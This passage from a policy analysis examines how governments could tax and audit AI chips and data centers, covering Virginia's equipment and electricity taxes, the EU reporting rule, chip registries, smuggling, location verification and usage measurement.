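Virginia has a large set of such records because it exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment. Operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software purchases in fiscal year 2025, for a tax benefit of about $1.94 billion, according to the research firm Uptime Institute (2026). Operators have a reason to list every purchase when they claim the exemption but to leave some out of their county property tax returns, so comparing the two lists would be an inexpensive way to audit them.

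Uptime Institute cautions, however, that operators reported these figures themselves and nobody independently verified them. The Virginia Department of Taxation's annual report on the exemption, *Virginia Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026), has to give only total spending, which doesn't help in auditing a particular company. Small owners would not appear in these records because the exemption is for operators that commit to large investments.

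### Virginia's county equipment taxes

Some places have taxed AI hardware for years as business equipment. Virginia's counties, for example, tax servers and the chips inside them annually. The owner files a list, usually by May 1, of the equipment it had in the county on January 1, with the year of purchase and the original cost. In most counties an elected official called the commissioner of the revenue then works out the taxable value.

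County officials value computer equipment using a fixed schedule rather than appraising each machine. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, has valued it at 50% of its original cost in the first year, then 40%, 30% and 20%, and 10% from the fifth year on. Prince William County's schedule falls faster, from 50% to 35%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A fixed schedule leaves little room for argument about what a used H100 would fetch, but it gives the wrong value for most machines.

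The example site, with its $300 million of equipment, would owe $6.2 million in the first year and $18.7 million over five years at Loudoun's long-standing rate of $4.15 per $100 of assessed value. A single $30,000 chip would cost its owner about $1,870 in tax over those five years. The site would owe $13.3 million over five years in Prince William, at the present rate of $3.70. The percentage of cost at which a county first assesses equipment matters as much as the tax rate. The site's first bill at Henrico's rate of $2.60 would be $7.8 million on full cost, but $3.9 million if the county assessed new equipment at half its cost.

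The AI Now Institute points out that Prince William's rate, formerly $2.15, applies to computers in every business. The county therefore does not need to decide whether a server is in a data center. Henrico's $2.60 rate applies only to data center equipment, so an owner there can gain by describing a server room as an office.

Audits rely mainly on records. A county auditor can compare the return with the company's equipment ledger, purchase invoices and the depreciation schedule from its federal income tax return, and may walk through the building to see whether the list is plausible. The auditor needs to check the purchase year as carefully as the number of machines. In Loudoun, an owner who reports second-year equipment as fourth-year equipment halves the tax on it, and counting the servers would not reveal the false age.

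The penalties for failing to report equipment are mild. If a county finds unreported equipment, it can generally bill the owner for the current year and the three before it, plus interest and a penalty of up to 10% of the tax for failing to file. Leaving aside interest and any criminal charge, with a 10% penalty, hiding equipment saves money on average unless the chance of detection is above 91%. A large data center company may well face a chance that high, because it can't conceal a building the size of several football fields and an auditor will ask for its books. A small firm with one rack of servers is much less likely to.

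The taxes still raise a lot of money. Loudoun expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers this year (Sowers, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, 2026), though that includes taxes on land and buildings as well as equipment. Data centers pay almost half of the county's property taxes and have allowed it to cut the rate on homes by nearly 40%, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (*The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills 2026*, 2026). These figures don't prove that the returns are accurate, but they do show that a county government can run a hardware tax with declarations and ordinary audits.

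Forecasting the revenue has been harder. In 2021 Loudoun found that its data center revenue would fall about $60 million short of its estimate. The county usually adopts its budget in April, before most returns are due, so it has to guess how much equipment companies bought the previous year. Small changes in their purchases have large effects on revenue. Suppose companies in a county buy $10 billion of servers every year and scrap them after five years. On Loudoun's schedule the taxable value is $15 billion. If they skip a year of purchases and keep the old machines running, the taxable value drops 27%, to $11 billion, even though they still have as many servers and report them honestly.

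A shortfall in tax revenue may mean that companies are waiting for the next generation of chips rather than evading the tax. Sales reports would help a county distinguish between delayed purchases and evasion, and would arrive months before the tax returns.

### Virginia's electricity surtax

In July 2026 Virginia added a statewide tax that depends much less on what owners declare. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data center operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years. The tax covers facilities with equipment to handle at least 1 megawatt of power and cooling, and exempts those that mainly provide internet access or communication services. The example site would owe about $964,000 a year at full load.

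The tax was part of a budget compromise that let data centers keep their sales tax exemption through 2035. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* describes the deal as essentially what industry lobbyists had asked for, and estimates that the exemption costs the state about three times the maximum that the new tax can raise.

The law defines an operator as anyone who owns, operates or occupies a data center, so several companies at one site could qualify. If they do, whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax on the power supplied through it. In a shared building the landlord often holds the account, so the state can bill the landlord without finding out who owns which server, and leave the landlord to recover the money from its tenants. Salinas's federal bill leaves open who owes the tax when several companies share a site.

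The utility adds the tax to the bill as a separate line and passes the money to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities. This gives the state both a third-party report and a form of withholding. The operator files nothing for power from the grid.

Electricity that the operator generates on site, or receives over a private line, doesn't pass through a utility's meter. The operator has to report this "self-supplied" electricity every quarter to the Department of Environmental Quality, which must verify the figures with the commission. The operator pays the tax separately, with a monthly return due by the end of the following month, so it could make three payments before either agency looks at the first.

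Gas suppliers' records would give the state a rough check on these returns. If a data center bought gas containing 300 million kilowatt-hours of energy, its generators probably produced between 100 million and 150 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. At a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference between those two figures is $550,000. The generators' rated efficiency would narrow that range. A sealed, independently tested meter on each generator would be a better check. The law lets the commission issue additional rules, so it may be able to require these meters.

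The first collections were well below forecast. The commission told state senators in October that the tax should have raised about $100 million for July and August but had brought in about $26 million (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). Officials were still "optimistic" about collecting $600 million in a year (Kutner, 2026, *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*). The next payment was much larger, with revenue from the tax reaching $66.5 million in October and $91.4 million for the first four months of the fiscal year (Schmidt, 2026, *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*).

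Evasion is unlikely to explain most of the early gap. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million over two months implies that Virginia's data centers drew about 1.6 gigawatts on average. If October's $66.5 million was all for September, they would have drawn more than 8 gigawatts that month, but their electricity use did not grow fivefold between August and September. More likely, the first payment left out many accounts, and October's included some of the missing money. A utility knows how much power a customer uses, but it may have had no record of whether the customer's building met the legal definition of a data center.

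To reach $600 million by the end of June, the state must average about $64 million a month from November on. October's total was slightly higher, but if it included late payments for the summer, the normal monthly figure is lower.

The state can keep at most $600 million a year for its general budget. Anything above that, after the commission's costs, goes into a fund that refunds operators in proportion to the tax they paid. If operators owed $700 million in total and one of them evaded $10 million of that, the state would still receive its $600 million, and the loss would come out of the other operators' refunds. So when revenue exceeds the cap, an evader's competitors have the most to gain from catching it, but they can't see its returns.

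### Europe's reporting duty

The European Union asks operators for much more information than Virginia does, but no tax depends on it. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report each year on their energy and water use, floor area and waste heat, among other things. A 2024 regulation added measures of server and storage capacity. The threshold is half of Virginia's, so the rule covers smaller sites, but it exempts data centers used for defense. The first reports, covering 2023, were due in September 2024.

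Most operators did not comply with the EU's reporting rule for data centers. In its first assessment, published in 2025, the European Commission had reports from only a little over a third of the data centers it thought the rule covered. Many of those reports had gaps or implausible values, as one would expect from a new form with unfamiliar measures and little checking. Member states decide the penalty, and an operator that ignored the first deadline faced little risk of one.

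Governments also disagree with transparency campaigners about who should see the data. The directive requires operators to publish their figures, except where the law protects business secrets. Under the later regulation, the figures for individual data centers are confidential and the Commission publishes only totals. Operators argue that detailed figures would show competitors how much capacity they have and could help an attacker choose a target. Campaigners answer that people who live near a data center should be able to find out how much water and power it uses, and that blanket confidentiality covers more than actual business secrets.

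A tax authority could accept the secrecy, since tax returns are confidential anyway. The low response rate would be a bigger problem. The EU relied on operators to report their own data, whereas Virginia gets most of its figures from utilities, which already bill their customers every month. If the EU taxed data centers, it could ask electricity suppliers to list every customer above 500 kilowatts and use the list to find operators that had failed to report.

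### Owners who leave no matching record

The tax authority can check owners' returns against outside reports only where someone other than the owner has reported the hardware. This excludes all chips sold before the reporting duty begins. The authority could ask sellers for old invoices, but it would depend on owners to declare chips that have changed owners since.

Resellers can make even new chips hard to trace. A small trading company might buy 500 chips, sell them to several customers and close before its first report is due. The original seller's report would then lead to a company that no longer has any chips, staff or records. Requiring resellers to report helps mainly with those that plan to stay in business.

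Private sales are harder to catch. American online marketplaces report a seller's income to the IRS only if the seller takes in more than $20,000 and makes more than 200 sales in a year, so they wouldn't report someone who sells one used H100. The reports also don't identify the buyers or the goods. American businesses have to report cash payments of more than $10,000, which covers a dealer who sells a $30,000 card for cash but not a private person who does the same.

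The tax authority can easily find owners who never file if a seller, lender or utility has reported them, because it holds a report with no matching return. Without such a report, it has no reason to write to them. Four H100 cards bought privately and run in a basement use about 1.4 kilowatts, slightly less than a portable heater, and the utility couldn't tell from the electricity bill which of the two was running.

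## Tracking chips from the factory to their present location

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a tax authority could also record each chip at the factory, before any owner has a chance to hide it. Keeping the record accurate is harder, because a chip may pass through several companies and countries before it wears out.

### A few factories

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make almost all advanced processors. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that because there are so few plants, governments could monitor every new AI chip and, if necessary, halt production.

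An auditor could also check one supplier's figures against another's. Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers sold 40 million stacks in a year and a typical AI chip used eight, the packaging plants could have built at most 5 million chips. If chip companies reported only 4 million, the auditor would ask what happened to the other 8 million stacks. A tax authority has little reason to worry about a secret factory, since an advanced plant costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build.

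Factory records can name the wrong customer. The Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC would have known how many chips it made but not who the real buyer was.

Most of these plants are also outside the United States, and the IRS can't order a Taiwanese manufacturer to hand over its records. It could get much of the same information from Nvidia and AMD, which are American companies, or Congress could make factory records a condition of importing chips. The US government already influences foreign plants through export rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. The rule presumes that advanced chips from designers without US approval are restricted, and gives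 the plants that make and package them fewer ways to show otherwise.

### Charging once or charging every year

If the government collects a tax once, from the maker or importer, it barely has to track chips. A few companies would pay most of the tax, and they already keep audited records of their sales. A one-time charge of about 6.2% on a $30,000 chip would raise the $1,870 that Loudoun County collects over five years, but sooner.

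A one-time tax needs a rule for chips that nobody sells. Google designs its own AI chips and runs many of them in its own data centers, so the law would have to treat putting a chip into service as a sale and assign the chip a price. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so a federal tax on makers would have to exempt chips bound for other countries. A seller could then report an export to Canada but deliver the chips in Texas.

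A one-time tax also misses every chip sold before the tax began, and the buyer of a chip that fails after a year pays as much as the buyer of one that runs for six. If Congress raised the rate in 2030, owners of chips bought in 2028 would pay nothing more. An annual tax on ownership avoids these problems, but the tax authority needs to know each chip's current owner every year. If a state or county levies the tax, it also needs to know where the chip is.

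### A tariff that depends on the chip's destination

The United States began taxing AI chips at the border in January 2026, when President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of them. The proclamation defined the class by upper and lower limits on computing speed and memory bandwidth, which covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but excluded Nvidia's faster B200. The administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for a share of the revenue. Since those chips came from Taiwan and had to pass through the United States for testing, the government could collect its share when they entered.

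The administration did not want its chip tariff to raise costs for American companies, so it exempted chips for use in US data centers, startups, research and development, repairs, the public sector, and consumer and industrial products outside data centers. Whether an importer owed the tariff therefore depended on how the chip would be used after import. A tariff on every H200 would have needed no tracking after the border.

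Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 H200s worth $30,000 each. The duty is $7.5 million if the chips are going on to China, and nothing if they are going to a data center in Ohio. A customs officer can read the model number on the box but can't tell where the chips will end up. The importer can name a real data center, take delivery there and ship the chips abroad six months later. To catch this, customs would have to know where the chips were long after they cleared the port, and the law would have to specify how long they must stay in Ohio to keep the exemption. The importer saves $7,500 per chip by lying, about four times what Loudoun would collect on the same chip over five years.

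Customs could shift the burden of proof to importers by charging everyone the duty at the border and refunding it after, say, a year of proven use in an American data center. The government would then already have collected the duty on any chip that disappeared. But honest companies would in effect be lending the government 25% of the price of their hardware for a year.

Exemptions have the same effect in export control. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, however, it exempts deals with qualifying users headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports them.

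### What a chip registry would record

An annual tax, or a one-time tax with many exemptions, would work best with a registry listing each chip's current owner and address. Motor vehicle departments keep similar records for cars. The registry's size shouldn't be a problem, since American states register more than 280 million vehicles and the world has perhaps a tenth as many AI chips.

The chip maker would start each registry entry at the factory by reporting the chip's model, rated speed and serial number. A printed serial number is easy to copy onto another card. Recent Nvidia data center chips also hold a private key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages. The registry would store the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. To pass one chip off as another, someone would need to extract the other chip's private key from its hardware.

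At the first sale, the seller would add the buyer's name, the price and the delivery address to the registry. The delivery address matters because an invoice alone is a poor guide to location. Caro (2026) points out in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, 18% of its revenue, but sent less than 2% of its shipments there. Customers were using Singapore offices to handle invoices. A registry built from billing addresses would have listed billions of dollars' worth of chips in the wrong country.

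The next entries in the registry depend on people with less reason to keep careful records. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the final user. At each sale, the seller should have to report the buyer, and the buyer should have to confirm. The law could keep the seller liable for the tax until the buyer confirms. A company that sold 100 chips without telling the registry would then keep receiving tax bills for them, so it would have a good reason to report the sale.

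CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a single body, such as the Commerce Department, the chip designers or a trusted third party, be responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after several sales. If each exporter kept its own list, a chip could drop off one list without appearing on another.

Owners would also have to report when they move chips or replace broken ones. If 5% of chips fail each year, the 10,000-chip example site would report 500 replacements. Registering whole servers would reduce the paperwork, but a server entry doesn't show whether someone has removed two of the eight chips inside.

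Scrapping is the easiest step to fake, because an owner can end a chip's tax bill by reporting it as scrapped. The registry could ask for a recycler's certificate or for the chip itself. It could also keep the public key of every chip reported as scrapped. If one of these chips later signed a message, for instance when a new owner asked the maker for support, the signature would show that the report was false.

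### The chips already sold

A new registry would have no records of the chips that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI estimated there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

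78% is impressive for a count made without any legal power to demand answers. A tax authority could likely do better, since it can require invoices from sellers and returns from owners. But the largest technology companies are the easiest owners to trace and would probably have registered anyway, so a registry would need to find the owners who are still unknown.

It is also much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI's separate catalog of data centers covers buildings housing only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. The catalog deliberately included only large, visible sites, so a wider search could find more. A national tax on owners could begin with the 78%, but a county tax would need addresses that nobody outside the companies has collected.

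To get older chips registered, the authority could set a deadline and waive penalties for owners who register before it. If buyers had to confirm that each chip was already in the registry, law-abiding companies would refuse to buy unregistered chips, and owners would have to sell them at a discount or keep them. Nvidia and the server makers could also require registration before they repair a chip. These measures would not persuade someone who plans to run a few old chips at home until they break, without selling or repairing them.

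The problem of older chips shrinks with time. If 20 million older chips were in use when a registry began and makers sold 10 million new ones a year, the older chips would be a third of the total after four years, even if nobody scrapped any. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a government tracked every new chip, it would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start.

### How chips leave the record

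Smuggling shows how records can fail when buyers will pay a lot to evade them. A year after the United States restricted chip exports to China, the think tank CNAS (2023) estimated that Chinese buyers could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. Tavenner cites a more recent estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten separate schemes. The total is uncertain because it depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected, and Feldgoise notes that it makes a big difference whether that share is 50% or 90%.

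Nvidia's account has also changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and noted that one of Nvidia's systems weighed nearly two tonnes. Caro reports that on December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

In a case that US prosecutors announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to the prosecutors, workers replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand and described the goods on shipping papers as ordinary electrical parts, so even a complete customs record of the shipment would have been false. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers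 to trace other routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also traced the ownership of an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips through several companies. A tax authority could use the same kinds of records, but it would get results months or years after the chips had moved.

The 450,000 smuggled chips are about 2% of Epoch AI's worldwide count. Missing them would cost little revenue if the tax were meant to raise money, but it would be a serious problem if the tax were meant to slow AI development, because that many chips could fill one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

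A tax would also give people less reason to hide chips than an export ban does. A smuggler can sell a banned chip at a large markup to a buyer with no legal source, whereas evading a tax like Loudoun's saves only a small part of the chip's price. The smuggling cases are therefore better evidence of how records fail than of how many owners would falsify them to evade a tax.

### Declarations and inspections

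The three main ways for an authority to check a chip's location are to ask the owner, to send someone to look, and to time how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

The cheapest method is to ask the company where its chips are. An officer of the company signs a declaration listing the serial numbers of the chips at each address. A dishonest officer can sign a false declaration, but the signature makes a later excuse harder to believe, which helps the authority prove fraud and charge the higher penalty.

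Inspections are more convincing, and inspectors don't have to see every chip. Suppose 5% of the chips in a registry are missing from their registered addresses. An inspector who looks for n randomly chosen chips has a 0.95^n chance of finding them all. When n is 59, that chance is just under 5%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip.

The number of checks an inspector needs depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the registry. If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the registry lists 10,000 chips or 10 million. If 1% are missing, the inspector needs 299 checks for the same chance, and if 10% are missing, only 29.

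A single missing chip proves that the registry is wrong but doesn't show how wrong. To estimate a 5% rate of missing chips to within one percentage point, the authority would need about 1,800 checks. It also has to sample individual chips at random rather than whole buildings, so checking 59 chips might require trips to 59 buildings. Visiting one building and checking everything inside would be cheaper, but if all the missing chips belonged to one of 20 equally sized sites, a visit to a random site would have only a 5% chance of finding the problem.

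A tax inspector should also sample different registry entries than an export-control inspector would. A tax on ownership loses no revenue if the owner of a missing chip still declares it and pays the tax. The authority loses money when owners falsely report that they have scrapped chips, sold them abroad or moved them to another state. It would do better to draw its 59 entries from chips reported as scrapped, sold abroad or moved, and ask for the dead chips or the shipping records. To find chips that were never in the registry, inspectors have to pick chips from the racks and look up their numbers. That helps only in buildings the authority knows about and has the right to enter.

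Owners shouldn't know in advance which chips the inspector will ask for. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random or short-notice ones, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. They could also bring in equipment for the auditors to find. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers to China. The indictment alleges that the group set out thousands of dummy servers for auditors to count. An inspector could tell a server from an empty case by asking the machine to sign a message with its private key.

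### Timing a chip's reply

An authority can also work out how far away a chip is by timing its signed reply to a message. The authority sets up "landmark" servers at known places, and one of them sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, which is a form of attestation. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

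Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the whole exchange takes 1 millisecond, the signal spent at most half a millisecond going each way, so the chip is within about 100 kilometers of the landmark. In general,

maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to compute a signature. If the network takes 1 millisecond and the signature takes 4, the server measures 5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 500 kilometers. A careful authority would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a 1-millisecond reply could come from up to 150 kilometers away.

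A circle this wide is enough for export controls. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. The chips must be within 1,000 kilometers, or 1,500 if the signal travels by radio, and China is farther away than that. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, chip security researcher Erich Grunewald says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be. The method doesn't give officials the exact address, and owners may prefer that.

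Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing a chip's replies, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often can't get through data center walls and are too easy to fake. A fast reply is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged that the timing method seemed feasible and fairly cheap, using only software on existing chips. According to FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, a small team of software engineers later built a working version for the H100 in a few weeks. That is good evidence that the method works when a chip's owner cooperates, but not that it works on millions of chips or against an owner who wants it to fail.

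The method would be of little use to a county. A circle of 100 kilometers around Ashburn, the center of Loudoun's data center industry, includes Prince William County, Washington and parts of Maryland and West Virginia. If 5,000 servers were moved across the county line, a different government would receive the tax, but the timing would barely change.

An exporter wants to show that its chips are close to an approved place, but an owner evading an American tax wants them to look far away, and delaying replies has that effect. Chips in Virginia could wait 30 milliseconds before answering a landmark in Virginia, and the result would be consistent with a data center 3,000 kilometers away. The authority should therefore not treat a slow reply as evidence that a chip has left. If an owner says its chips are in Iceland and therefore not taxable, it should have to produce a fast reply to a landmark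 in Iceland.

A fast reply shows that something holding the chip's private key is near the landmark, but not who owns the chip or what it is doing. If someone extracts the key, another machine near the landmark can answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies this as the main security problem. A chip that doesn't reply might be broken, in a warehouse, on a network with no outside connection, or in another country. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or storage, and suggests using it to decide where to send inspectors.

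CSET reached a similar conclusion after comparing five kinds of method, including video inspections and inventory software. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. They were modelling American officials who have to send inspectors around the world, so a county assessor who can drive to the data center in 20 minutes would have much lower costs.

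Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers within opaque layers of infrastructure, and that a chip's location means little without context. The first point seems too strong, since a chip with its own key can respond to a location check from inside a server. The second applies to taxes too. A customer in another country may be renting a chip located in Singapore, so the chip's location alone can't determine who owes a tax on its use.

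US investigators have used a simpler method for selected shipments, hiding tracking devices in them, according to a Reuters report summarized in Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*. This may be a sensible way to gather evidence against suspected smugglers, but tracking a company this way just because it owes tax would be hard to justify.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these checks for exports. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. The version the committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable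 and using techniques feasible when the bill becomes law.

The department could choose among several mechanisms for confirming that a chip is still in a permitted place. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) lists on-site audits, signed legal statements and location trackers as possibilities. It expects the cost to companies to stay below roughly $200 million a year, the threshold for a major federal mandate on the private sector. If a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location and was not repaired within a reasonable time, the company would have to tell the department. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering.

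The department would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and could require them up to two years after that. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might not begin until December 2027, and stronger ones might not begin until the end of 2030. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the basic checks. The March version would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and final user, which would amount to a registry.

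House and Senate negotiators have put the Act into the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that lawmakers were on track to approve the new export controls within days. As of December 9, the Act was not yet law. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defense bill that day, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

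Chip companies have opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

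A supporter's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence, but one of Nvidia's own products also suggests that tracking chips' location is feasible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. The industry's objection is stronger if "feasible" means reliable against a determined smuggler, because neither Nvidia's tool nor the method demonstrated on the H100 has been shown to be that reliable. But the objection is weak against the bill as a whole, because the department could choose on-site audits, which need no new technology.

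The Act would do little directly to help enforce an American tax, because it applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, not to those in American data centers. It could still make such a tax cheaper to enforce. If Nvidia adds timed replies to its chips to satisfy the export rules, it will probably find it simpler to add them to every chip than to make a separate version for American customers. Congress would then need to pass a law letting the IRS use the replies, but the chips would not have to be redesigned.

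## Measuring how much a chip is used

An inventory of chips is enough to check a tax on owning them, but not a tax on using them. Utility meters can provide the missing data if the law taxes kilowatt-hours, and sales records can if it taxes revenue. A tax on the computation the chips perform is much harder to check.

### Two tax bills for the same building

The example site's 10,000 H100s can each perform about 10^15 operations a second, so together they can do at most about 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. Utilization is the share of this maximum that they actually do. If the tax is 3 cents per 10^18 FLOP, the site owes $3.8 million at 40% utilization, when it performs about 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, and $1.9 million at 20%.

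An inspector can't tell which tax bill is right just by counting the chips. An owner who runs them at 40% utilization but declares 20% saves $1.9 million a year without hiding any chips. The table lists six ways to check the declared utilization, from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it measures | Whom the authority must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity readings | Energy used | The utility | In use |
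| Billing logs | Chip-hours or tokens sold | The cloud provider | In use |
| Outside sensors | Network traffic, or a chip's electric current | Whoever installs and guards the sensors | Laboratory tests |
| Remote tests | How fast a chip solves a puzzle | In principle, nobody at the site | Laboratory tests |
| Signed counters | Work recorded by the chip itself | The chip's designer | Years away |
| Full access | Individual requests, which an auditor re-runs | The owner, to log every request | Partly demonstrated |

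### Electricity readings

Every operation takes energy, so a site's electricity use puts an upper limit on how much work its chips could have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring as ready now for rough checks.

The difficulty is that operations take different amounts of energy. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and operations in shorter formats take less energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. Within the 16-bit format, an operation took between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. Across all formats, the most energy-intensive operation took about 25 times as much energy as the least energy-intensive.

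Suppose that, after subtracting cooling and idle power, the example site used 35 million kilowatt-hours for computing. Its chips ran at 40% utilization if each operation took 1 picojoule, but at 20% if each took 2, so the same meter reading is consistent with two different tax bills. If the auditor also doesn't know the number format, the A100's full range of energy per operation would allow any utilization from 2% to 51%.

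The reading still sets an upper limit on how much the chips could have been used. If the site had used only 17.5 million kilowatt-hours for computing, 40% utilization would have been impossible at 1 picojoule per operation.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested what a dishonest operator could do. In one test, a chip did hidden work equal to 41% of its capacity and used no more electricity than in an honest run. They calculated that an electricity meter, even combined with a check on the number format, can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format than declared work. Re-running the declared work and observing the chip's clock speed, among other checks, would cut this to 6%, if the hidden work resembled ordinary AI work. But no method of observing the clock speed is ready, and the team measured individual chips, so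 the figures for a whole building could differ.

A tax authority could avoid the dispute by assuming an average, such as 1.5 picojoules per operation. At the example site, its estimate would then be at most a third too high or too low, if it knew the number format. But a tax that converts kilowatt-hours to operations at a fixed rate is just an electricity tax, which Virginia already collects.

### Billing logs

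Cloud providers record how many chips each customer rents, of what type and for how long, so they can bill the customer. At the example site, the logs would show that customers rented about 70 million of the 87.6 million available chip-hours. Ansari rates such records as usable now but notes that they leave out computers on customers' own premises. The authority would have to trust the provider, though it could compare a sample of the logs with customers' invoices.

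Chip-hours measure time, so they don't show how much work a chip did. A rented H100 can do up to 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, but a customer with badly written software may get a tenth of that. To find out how much work the customer did, the authority would need the provider's performance data or the customer's records.

A tax authority could still use the logs to look for unreported work. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, verifiers check parts of it, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. The tax authority could charge the unaccounted-for hours at the maximum rate. If the owner of the example site accounted for 83 million chip-hours, the other 4.6 million would add about $500,000 to the bill.

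Token bills are closer to what a token tax would charge for, but a customer can't easily check them. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the customer usually sees only the text. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test for detecting misreported token counts. An independent auditor with access to the model sends it queries and compares the reported counts with what the model should produce. About 70 queries were enough to reliably flag a provider that misreported.

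The test is meant to protect customers who pay by the token from providers that report too many tokens, whereas a tax evader wants to report too few. But if a company bills its customers in full and reports a lower total to the tax authority, thousands of other companies' accounts will contain evidence of the difference.

### Sensors outside the chip

An authority that doesn't trust the operator's records could install its own sensors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors record physical signals such as power use. Both could be added to existing data centers, although the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Engineers still have to develop suitable devices, protect them from tampering and work out how to interpret the data.

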